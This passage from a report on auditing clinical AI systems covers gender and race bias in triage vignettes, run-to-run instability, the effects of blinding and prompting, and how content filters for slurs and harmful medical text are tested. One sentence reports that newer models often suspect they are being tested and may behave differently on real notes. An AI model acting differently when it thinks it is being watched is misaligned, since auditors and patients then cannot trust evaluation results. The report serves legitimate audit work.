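| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 points, woman less urgent |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | 0.5 points, man less urgent |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 1.8 points, man less urgent |

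Two of the five models, DeepSeek and Gemini, under-triaged women, giving the woman's version the less urgent level significantly more often than the man's. Young and Matthews describe Nemotron's bias against men as weak because its ratio is close to 1, but Nemotron's net shift is as large as Gemini's. The ratio is close to 1 because Nemotron changed its answer often in both directions, so an audit should report the net shift as well.

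DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where the woman was rated less urgent in 91 flips and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio rose with the patient's age, from 0.91 for adults under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. A study that Young and Matthews cite found that, in human care for heart attacks, younger women have the largest excess of deaths compared with men. An auditor who tested only for known human biases could therefore miss the older patients, for whom Gemini's bias was largest.

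### Answers that change on their own

A language model may give a different answer when it receives an identical case again. Young and Matthews treated flip rates below 5% as random variation, and all five models exceeded that rate. But they chose this threshold before running the models and checked it only on Gemini. When they ran the same 499 cases through Gemini twice, two answers changed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this random variation with a test program called FairMedAgent. They wrote 16 invented cases and had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, take each one through triage, ordering tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. They ran every case ten times without changing anything and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs make 45 possible pairs, so comparing each pair on six decisions in 16 cases gives 4,320 comparisons. The two runs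 disagreed in 374 comparisons, or 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

This rate is the instability floor, and it varied widely between decisions. The decision on whether to move a patient to intensive care changed in 2.2% of comparisons, and the decision on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs changed in 17.9%. The model had no criteria for the drug decision, so some of that variation may come from the vague question. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. For Haiku, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same way all ten times, so all the instability came from the other 21.

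The floor also depends on how the model is run. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the floor fell to zero for three of the four models run on the team's own computer and to 2.7% for the fourth. A model running on an outside company's servers still had a floor of 2.3%. Hospitals that use a vendor's online service therefore can't assume that temperature 0 will make answers repeatable.

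It might seem that an auditor could subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the rest bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Suppose a model admits the patient with probability p in one version of a case and q in the other. The versions get different decisions if the model admits one and not the other:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Running the first version twice gives two different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor, and the second version's floor is 2q(1 − q). Rearranging gives:

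expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

The effect of identity is q − p, but it raises the flip rate by only the square of that difference. An effect of 10 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by one percentage point. The table gives four examples.

| Probability, first version | Probability, second version | Floor, first version | Floor, second version | Expected flip rate |
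|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected flip rate is 0.50, the same as the first version's floor, so an auditor who measured only that floor would see no sign of the 10-point effect. With 0.6 and 0.7, the flip rate is below the first version's floor, even though the effect is just as large. With 0.9 and 0.8, it is eight points above the floor, so an effect of the same size looks much more obvious.

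A signed test does better because random variation is equally likely to go in either direction. In 1,000 pairs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the model would admit only the second version about 300 times and only the first about 200 times. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 100,000 audits. However, a signed test can miss bias if a model favors women in some cases and men in others, because the effects can cancel out.

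### Hiding the patient's identity

The obvious remedy is to remove identity from the text before the model reads it. Young and Matthews did this by deleting the line with the patient's name, age and gender and replacing pronouns with "they". They also tried an instruction to ignore demographics and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The flip rates were:

| Model | Standard prompt | Identity hidden | Fairness instruction | Step by step |
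|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

Removing the identifying line makes Keisha's case and DeShawn's case the same text, so the "identity hidden" column compares two runs of identical input. It appears to measure each model's instability floor and can't show whether the remedy worked. Young and Matthews, however, conclude from it that hiding identity nearly eliminated Gemini's sensitivity to gender and made Nemotron less consistent. They also count the remedy as effective against DeepSeek's bias because the model's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00, though its flip rate hardly changed.

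This reading of the column changes the meaning of the study's main result. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers at least about as often on identical text as when the patient's gender changed. Their flip rates are therefore no evidence that gender affects them, though the comparison is rough because the blinded text also lacks the patient's age and may be harder to triage consistently. Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, however, flipped much more often when gender changed.

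DeepSeek is an example of the problem the formula describes. Its flip rate was almost identical to its apparent floor, yet it had the strongest bias against women of the five models, visible only in the direction of the flips. The formula is for yes-or-no decisions and triage has five levels, but as an approximation, a uniform 4.4-point effect would raise the flip rate by only 0.2 points.

In an additional test on DeepSeek, changing only the gender word and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, gave 1.02. Changing the gender word and pronouns is therefore enough to produce a bias in this model.

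The evidence about age is weaker. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 when Young and Matthews hid name and gender but kept age, and 1.00 when they hid age too. They conclude that age accounts for part of the bias. However, the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, which cannot favor either gender except by chance, while the 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded text with the original. This change of comparison alone could explain the difference between the ratios.

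Hiding identity also lowered some models' agreement with the triage levels that nurses had assigned. Young and Matthews measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemini's score barely changed, from 0.598 to 0.584, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.535 to 0.446 and Nemotron's from 0.436 to 0.208. Removing age probably caused some of this drop, since the same symptoms can be more dangerous in an older patient.

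A paired test cannot show whether hiding identity protects real patients, because the two versions of a case differ only in the patient's stated identity and become identical once it is hidden. A real record may still reveal the patient's identity through medications, past illnesses or the wording of a complaint. To test whether hiding identity works, a hospital would have to remove stated identity from real patients' records and compare the system's errors between groups.

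### Asking for fairness or for reasoning

The fairness instruction told models to use only clinical signs of severity and to treat identical cases the same way. It reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano had been close to balanced, but its ratio fell to 0.80 and its flip rate nearly quadrupled, a net shift of 4.2 points toward less urgent triage for men. A hospital that added such an instruction without testing it could introduce a new bias.

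Step-by-step prompting worsened the results more. It had the model identify the complaint, evaluate the vital signs, consider what resources the patient would need, and then choose a level. Agreement with the nurses fell for all five models, and the flip rate rose for all except Gemini. Gemini's flip rate hardly changed only because the model put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, whatever their gender.

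Young and Matthews suggest that models asked to list risk factors treat each one as a reason to raise the urgency level. This fits Gemini's results. Longer answers also allow more random variation, which might explain much of the rise in flips. The study didn't rerun identical cases with this prompt, so the rate of flips from chance alone is unknown.

Random variation is not the whole explanation, because the net shifts grew as well. DeepSeek's went from 4.4 to 8.6 points against women, and Nemotron's from 1.8 to 3.4 points against men. GPT-4.1-Nano went from near balance to 3.5 points against men. (DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35 at the same time, which would have looked like an improvement.)

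A technical fault could also explain some of the collapse. The prompt used numbered steps, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If a long answer hit the limit before the model gave a level, a program looking for a number from 1 to 5 might have picked up a step number instead. The study recorded only five answers as unreadable, but that does not rule this out.

Lee and colleagues provide independent evidence that step-by-step prompting can reduce accuracy. On cases from the same Boston database, it lowered agreement with nurses from 0.56 to 0.39. On a Korean dataset and on teaching cases from the Index's handbook, it made almost no difference. Hospitals should probably retest a system whenever they add a request for reasoning to its prompt. These results may not apply to models trained to reason before answering.

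### Reporting a flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps:

1. Run every version of every case several times, mixing the versions in random order. Within a version, change nothing.
2. Report the results separately for each decision, because floors differ so much between decisions.
3. Put each flip rate beside the floors of both versions. Use a signed test across cases to look for an overall direction, and repeated runs to estimate the effect in a single case.
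4. State the settings, and use the same ones as the hospital's live system.

The last step matters because temperature 0 may reduce noise but can also exaggerate an effect. If a change of identity moves the probability of admission from 0.49 to 0.51, a model that always picks the more likely answer will change its answer every time.

In a small trial by the same team, with six decisions for each of four cases, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) changed 6 of the 24 decisions. Rerunning identical prompts changed 5, so without this control, variation between runs could have been mistaken for an effect of the patient's identity. The team also found that one prompt in its reference version had been reworded, which made some of the comparisons invalid.

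Rerunning cases is practical. The main FairMedAgent measurement took 800 model calls, and some studies already include reruns. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran each version of 100 cases ten times, and the study of Chinese models ran every prompt 25 times. Omar and colleagues reran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions. But Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that totals can stay the same while many individual decisions change.

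The floor also determines how many cases an audit needs. Under the same assumptions as the earlier planning formula, the signed test needs roughly:

number of pairs = 7.84 × flip rate / (net shift)²

With a flip rate of 12%, detecting a shift of 4.4 points takes about 490 pairs. A shift of 2 points takes about 2,400, and a shift of 1 point about 9,400. EQUITRIAGE was large enough to detect shifts of these sizes, but an audit with 100 cases and one run of each would usually miss even the 4.4-point shift.

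### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether this removes racial bias. They used 120 emergency cases from the Boston database and 20 configurations, pairing each of five openly available models with four ways of arranging a team. Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies answered separately, then revised their answers twice after reading some or all of the others' decisions, and a final step chose the team's answer.

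In all 20 configurations, the Black version of a patient received more urgent triage on average than the White version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 would arise if one patient in 20 moved by one level and the rest stayed the same. Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent triage than White ones in nearly every configuration.

Random variation between runs could explain most of the changes in triage level, but not their direction. Before any discussion, changing the patient's race altered the level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and do not report how often the level changed for identical cases, so random variation alone might produce rates nearly as high. But when the level differed by race, Llama, one of the five models, rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the White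 version more urgent 11 times. The other four models also more often rated the Black version more urgent, by ratios between about 2.4 to 1 and 5 to 1.

It is less certain how far this result extends to other patients. All 20 configurations used the same 120 cases, so their matching results are much weaker evidence than 20 separate studies would be. In one arrangement, Llama's team gave the Black version more urgent triage in 14 of 360 comparisons and never gave it less urgent triage. Each case was run three times, so as few as five patients could account for all 14.

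Random variation also undermines the paper's claim that every model has some team arrangement that amplifies its bias. The models give their first answers before any discussion, so the team arrangement should not affect those answers. Yet the gap in Mistral's first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. Rerunning the same test can evidently change the gap by that much, and most of the changes the paper attributes to discussion are smaller. It seems safe to conclude that discussion did not remove the gap.

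Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy was the same for both races. On the 60 cases with a triage level to compare against, the average error for Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 of a level. An accuracy check of this kind could hardly have detected the bias, because the gaps in urgency were about as small as this difference in error. If most decisions are the same for both versions, average accuracy will be nearly the same too.

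The models' explanations would not have revealed it either. In a separate run, the team asked two models to give their reasons. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 comparisons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race. Some of the 62 differences would have occurred by chance, but the one-sided pattern remained.

Removing race only at the final step barely changed the gap, because the copies' triage levels already reflected it. Telling every copy to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of 20 configurations. Hiding race from every copy from the start necessarily reduced the gap to zero, because both versions of each case were then the same text. Accuracy on the 60 cases hardly changed.

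The paper's preferred remedy is to give each copy a different racial version of the patient and let the copies discuss the case. When every copy could read all the others' decisions, the gap between copies given the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. The copies then make one joint decision for all versions, so comparing the final answers cannot show a racial gap. Leaving out race would have the same effect with less computing, but neither method has been tested on records that reveal race indirectly.

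### What a changed word can show

A paired vignette tests whether changing a word changes a model's answer, but not which answer is right or whether either patient would be harmed. If a model gives the woman level 3 and the man level 2, it may have underestimated her urgency or overestimated his. Young and Matthews therefore call their results disagreements between versions and do not estimate clinical harm.

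More care is also not always better. Urgent triage for one patient may lengthen another's wait. An unnecessary mental health assessment can burden the patient, and an invasive procedure can cause injury. Wang and colleagues count the more urgent triage of Black patients as a harm because it depends on race and uses scarce resources. Someone who believes that emergency departments underestimate Black patients' needs might see it as a partial correction. The vignettes cannot settle this because they do not include patient outcomes.

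Finding no difference between versions of a patient does not prove that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a model may ignore an explicit label but respond to names, addresses or the style of a note. A model that undertreats everyone equally will also pass the test. Vignettes also leave out much of what a triage nurse would observe, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe.

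Studies disagree about which patients models favor, partly because they measure different decisions. Omar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that models recommended more urgent care for patients labeled Black. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave four models ten psychiatric cases with the patient's race stated, implied or absent. The models often proposed inferior treatment when race was stated or implied, although their diagnoses changed little. These findings are compatible because a model might rank a patient as more urgent and still recommend worse treatment. The psychiatric result is tentative because it rests on only ten cases.

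EQUITRIAGE found that models differ in which gender they favor, even when the cases and the decision are the same. Lee and colleagues gave several models 12 combinations of sex and race for each patient and found that differences between the sexes were larger in some racial groups. Wang and colleagues tested one model for gender bias and found none in its teams' final decisions. No general claim that language models favor men or women in triage fits these results.

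Another reason for caution is that none of these studies tested the strongest systems available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Omar and colleagues published in April 2025, and Lee and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. EQUITRIAGE included newer models, but most were small or inexpensive, and *Disparity Laundering* used open models that run on local machines. The results may still apply to hospitals that run older or smaller models to save money or keep records in-house.

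Newer, more capable models are not necessarily more consistent or less biased. In EQUITRIAGE, the two models that agreed best with the nurses were the two that under-triaged women. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models often suspect they are being tested. Their answers to artificial vignettes may therefore not match their behavior on real notes. A hospital can make its vignettes look less like tests by writing them in the format of its own records, and it should rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes.

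## Testing filters for slurs and harmful text

Paired vignettes test a model's decisions about patients, but not whether its notes and messages contain slurs or other harmful wording. Content filters are meant to stop such text, so an audit has to measure how much of it they miss, how much harmless text they block, and whether either error is more common for some groups of patients.

### How the three kinds of filter work

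A blocklist flags any text that contains a forbidden word. It is fast, and anyone who can read the list can predict what it will flag. But it ignores context, so a list that includes a sexual word will flag a gynecology note containing that word just as it would a pornographic advertisement. It also misses abusive words that aren't on the list.

A trained classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Its developers collect many texts, have people label them as harmful or harmless, and train the model until harmful texts tend to score higher. The filter blocks every text that scores above a threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial moderation services work this way too. A classifier can learn to tell the gynecology note from the advertisement, but probably only if its training texts included both kinds.

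A guard model applies a written policy, which a hospital can rewrite without retraining the model. This is useful because clinical notes contain sentences that a social network might ban. The wording of the policy affects the results, however, and Kuamr and colleagues put language-model filters at typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells filters of its own.)

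Any of these filters can check the text going into a language model, the text coming out, or both. An input filter may block a dictated note that quotes a patient's insult, even though the model's summary might have left the insult out. Only an output filter can catch a slur that the model adds. An audit should therefore test the filter in the position where the hospital uses it.

### Azure's severity levels

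Microsoft's Azure cloud service provides OpenAI's models with a filter built from trained classifiers. The filter grades the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The customer chooses a threshold for each category. At the "medium" threshold, the filter blocks only text graded medium or high.

Medium is the default in all four categories, for both prompts and replies, according to Microsoft's page on default policies. When the filter blocks a request, the hospital's software receives an error that names the category, so the hospital can count the blocks and see where they occur.

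The documentation labels the low threshold the least restrictive and the high threshold the most restrictive. This is backwards, because a low threshold blocks the most text. An administrator who trusted the labels could loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

The severity definitions classify terms used in a medical context as safe, and a slur quoted in a research paper, a dictionary or the media as low severity, so the default setting should let both through. The definitions do not mention a slur quoted in a patient's record.

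The severity descriptions are less clear about self-harm. Personal experiences of self-harm, including asking for professional help, count as low severity, while wishes or personal experiences concerning suicide count as medium. A psychiatric note that records a patient's wish to die could fit the medical, low or medium description, and the default setting would block it only if it were classed as medium.

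Microsoft trained and tested the text filter in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that accuracy may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests. A hospital with many patients who write in Arabic or Vietnamese would need to test the filter in those languages before relying on it.

### Measuring catches and false alarms

To test a filter, the auditor runs it on texts that people have already labeled harmful or harmless. The catch rate, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, corresponds to sensitivity, and the false alarm rate here counts harmless texts instead of healthy patients. For a classifier, both rates depend on the threshold. An invented classifier tested on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts might give these results:

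| Threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Catch rate | Harmless texts flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 96% | 120 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90% | 40 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 70% | 5 | 0.5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a filter's 96% catch rate or its 0.5% false alarm rate, even though no single threshold achieves both. To compare two filters fairly, an auditor can set their thresholds so that both filters have the same false alarm rate, such as 5%, and then compare their catch rates.

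A functional test shows which kinds of text a filter gets wrong, which overall rates do not reveal. It uses groups of short texts, with each group written to check one ability. For instance, the same slur can appear as abuse, in a quotation, in a denial that anyone said it, or as a name that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. A filter that responds only to the word will treat all four uses alike. Röttger and colleagues applied this method to hate speech classifiers in 2021 with a test suite called HateCheck.

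### A test set for a hospital

A hypothetical hospital could build a functional test from the kinds of text it handles. Each row below pairs harmless texts with harmful ones that share a topic or vocabulary, so a filter cannot do well just by recognizing the words.

| What the row tests | The filter should pass | The filter should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A psychiatric note that quotes the slur an agitated patient shouted at a nurse | A note whose author uses the same slur for the patient |
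| Anatomy | Findings from a genital examination | A sexual remark about the patient's body |
| Self-harm | An assessment stating that the patient denies suicidal thoughts | A reply that encourages a patient to self-harm |
| Reclaimed words | A patient's own word for their identity, recorded at their request | A message that uses this word as an insult |
| Dialect | A request for a repeat prescription written in African American English | An insult written in the same dialect |
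| Spelling | A surname or drug name that resembles a slur | A slur with a typing mistake |

The auditor should report each row separately. Suppose there are 50 harmless texts in each of the six rows, and the filter blocks 40 of the self-harm assessments and nothing else. The filter is unusable in psychiatry, although its overall false alarm rate of 13% might seem tolerable.

Fifty texts can reveal a failure on that scale but can't rule out a smaller one. If the filter blocks none of the 50, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate extends to about 7%. If it blocks none of 500, the interval extends to 0.7%.

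People will also disagree about some labels, especially in the rows on quotation and reclaimed words. At least two people should label each text independently, and the hospital should record their disagreements, because an error on a text they disagree about means less than one on a text they all consider harmless. Psychiatric staff and patients from the groups concerned are probably better placed to write and label these texts than the filter's vendor. The test set does not cover stereotypes that contain no offensive word, which filters may not flag.

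### The closing of Perspective API

Many published audits used an existing classifier instead of custom tests. Auditors ran a language model's output through Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for "toxicity", and reported how much of it scored as toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

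Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until December 31, 2026. It therefore still runs in early December 2026, but hospitals cannot use it for next year's audits, and nobody will be able to rerun older audits that used it after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which can serve as a fixed reference.

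Results from Perspective were already hard to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a public log of changes. When one study cited in the paper rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version of the classifier, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking. A hospital that used such a service every year could think its language model had improved when only the filter had changed. To detect this, it could keep a fixed set of labeled texts and run the filter on them before each audit.

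Perspective also had biases. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that the service flagged African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often, yet missed much of the hate directed at marginalized groups. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure these disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who labeled the training texts.

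Such biases are hardest to detect when developers use one classifier for several jobs. Some developers used Perspective both to filter their training data and to grade the finished model. If the classifier wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the model learns less of that dialect and then scores better for avoiding it. An audit should therefore use a different classifier from the one used in development, along with some texts that people have labeled.

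The replacements have some of the same problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets, and that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. A hospital can keep a fixed copy of an openly released guard model, but it also needs to keep the exact policy text, because a small change in wording may affect the results.

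### Seven systems on the same web text

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared seven systems on more than 300,000 sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were filters that developers use to clean training data:

- Hatebase, a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs.
- Shutterstock, a list of sexual terms.
- Dolma, a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.
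- HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

The other three were guard models of about the same size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Simple percentages would be misleading. Two filters that each flagged a random 5% of sentences would agree on about 90% of all sentences, because both would pass most of the text.

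MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed much less with either of them (0.34 and 0.30). The Shutterstock list, a plain list of sexual words, had a kappa of about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so both agreed more with the list than with Llama Guard. The other three training-data filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. HateBERT's weak agreement may be due to its threshold, since at the default setting it flagged only about one sentence in 1,000 in most groups.

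Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. None of the four training-data filters flagged 257,210 of the sentences, but each guard model labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe. About 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. MD-Judge mostly found toxic or demeaning content, including 2,948 sentences that had passed every filter. MD-Judge could be wrong about some of those sentences, so they may not all be misses.

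The systems also flagged some groups more often than others. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, according to whom the sentence mentions.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
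| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

All three guard models and the Shutterstock list more often flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people or women. Hatebase flagged those about transgender people less often because its list does not include slurs against them, which leaves them with less protection. The largest difference was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions and 6.5% for Western Europe.

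Stranisci and colleagues call this pattern "epistemic erasure". Developers remove text about these groups before training, so the model learns less about them, and a guard model may then block what the model writes about them. In a hospital, the model could write poorer notes about transgender patients, and the guard model could block those notes more often.

The percentages apply only to the paper's sample, not to ordinary text. The paper describes the sample as sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had flagged, so it contains far more sexual and abusive language than most writing. That description cannot be exact, because the four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%, rather than at least 100%. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so nearly all of them contained a sexual term. Perhaps many came from a few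 similar pages of sexual advertising.

The identity word may therefore not have triggered the flag. A paired test would settle this by changing "woman" to "man" in the same sentence and running the filter again, as auditors do with vignettes. The over-flagging of women and transgender people is consistent enough across the guard models to justify that test, but this audit does not show how much of the over-flagging the identity words cause.

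The team also showed two linguistics students 500 of the sentences and asked which they would remove from training data. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about how doctors examine a wart, although Dolma had flagged it and Qwen3Guard had labeled it controversial. These percentages overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46).

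A hospital can run a simpler check on its own filter by comparing false alarm rates on harmless notes about different patient groups. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 harmless notes per group, according to the planning formula given earlier.

### Filter results on medical text

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests about subjects such as poisoning, overdose and the misuse of anesthetics. For comparison, they used 1,000 harmless questions from medical licensing exams. According to the paper's appendix, two guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked over 98% of the dangerous requests, but also blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of the harmless questions, respectively. OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms but caught only 46% of the dangerous requests.

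The paper's figures conflict. Its main table gives false alarm rates of 7.4% for Llama Guard and 5.3% for ShieldGemma. It also reports that ShieldGemma blocked 1,044 of the 1,100 requests, which is 94.9%, but the percentage beside that count is 98.5%. The contrast between the guard models and the moderation service holds either way, but the choice between the two guard models depends on which false alarm rates are right.

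Blocking a request also removes any helpful answer the model would have given. Li and colleagues scored replies for safe helpfulness, which means withholding dangerous details while still offering useful guidance. Without a filter, the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the dangerous requests and scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. Adding the Llama Guard filter cut unsafe replies to 0.1%, but the score fell to 1.3 because users received a bare refusal. For OpenBioLLM, a medical model, the same filter cut unsafe replies from 61.8% to 0.1%. A filter is therefore much more useful for an unsafe model than for one that already handles dangerous requests well.

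Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, tested filters on harmful requests phrased in technical language. They report F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The table compares F1 on their medical prompts with F1 on a general set of prompts that OpenAI had published.

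| Filter | Medical prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.0% | 70.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| Azure | 21.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| WildGuard | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| ExpGuard | 91.2% | 77.3% |

Azure's filter had an F1 of 21.7% on the medical prompts, which means it caught about one harmful prompt in eight if it raised no false alarms. On the general prompts, however, it scored higher than any of the guard models in the table. The medical prompts included risks such as unqualified professional advice, which a filter for hate, sex, violence and self-harm is not designed to catch. A good score on general text therefore does not predict how well a filter catches other medical risks, but these results are not evidence that the commercial services miss slurs in clinical text.

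ExpGuard's lead on medical prompts is also less impressive than it looks. Choi and colleagues trained it on prompts produced the same way as the test prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests around terms from Wikipedia, three other language models labeled them, and human experts checked only the financial ones. On the public prompt tests, ExpGuard averaged 85.7% and WildGuard 84.2%.

The choice of harmful texts can affect a test's results as much as the choice of filter. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46% of the dangerous requests in the test by Li and colleagues but almost none in this test. ShieldGemma blocked nearly all the dangerous requests in the test by Li and colleagues, but a larger version of it had an F1 of only 38.5% in this one. A hospital should check what kinds of text a benchmark contains before using its results to choose a filter.

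In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) of Google Cloud investigated how much filters depend on telltale words. They paired each request that violated medical ethics with an acceptable one about the same condition and of similar length. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a small classifier built on the general-purpose text model BGE-Large caught 78.7% of the violations. It caught 52.5% when they generated new pairs without obvious signs of bad intent or good practice. An even smaller classifier fell from 55.7% to 33.7%. Both evidently relied more on particular words than on what the request meant.

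Training the whole model on a clinic's rules helped a lot. Broyde and Joshi wrote four rules for an imaginary clinic, covering privacy, medical advice, reading level and the clinic's reputation, and generated 500 texts that followed them and 500 that broke one. After training on similar texts, the BGE-Large classifier caught 98.2% of the violations with 0.4% false alarms. Google's Gemini model, which received the rules as instructions, caught 98.6% with 0.2% false alarms. The classifier took 39 milliseconds per text, and Gemini took 569.

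A combined filter passed a text if the classifier put the probability of a violation below 10% and blocked it if the probability was 90% or more. Only the texts in between, about 3% of the total, went to Gemini. This filter missed 3 of the 500 violations and raised no false alarms. Another version, which sent Gemini every text that scored above 50%, missed 16. The classifier passed 9 of these, and Gemini passed the other 7, which the classifier had correctly flagged.

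Broyde and Joshi tested on generated text, half of which broke a rule, and clinical experts did not review all of it. Real notes are messier and probably harder to classify. None of these three studies tested slurs or clinical notes where doctors quote them, so a hospital still needs its own test set.

### Reports of blocked psychiatric notes

Complaints on Microsoft's support forum provide some evidence about real notes. In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025), a developer of transcription software for psychologists and psychiatrists, reported that the self-harm filter kept blocking routine phrases, including statements that a patient had denied suicidal thoughts or had no intention of self-injury. Müller had already adjusted the filter settings and requested an exemption. A Microsoft staff moderator replied that the filter can wrongly treat such statements as unsafe and that carefully controlled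 clinical services can apply for exceptions.

A month later, another developer described a tool that turned recorded appointments into structured visit notes (Elhanafy, 2025, *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*). The tool sometimes failed to complete a note when the patient had mentioned violence or self-harm, even with the self-harm filter at its least strict setting.

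These reports come from individual software developers and do not establish how often the problem occurs or whether it persists. They do, however, describe the failure that the self-harm row of the test set is meant to detect. If it happens regularly, psychiatric patients' notes would be late or missing more often than other patients' notes. A hospital using such a tool could check by comparing the share of requests blocked in psychiatry with the share blocked in other departments.

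### Ten offensive texts in 10,000

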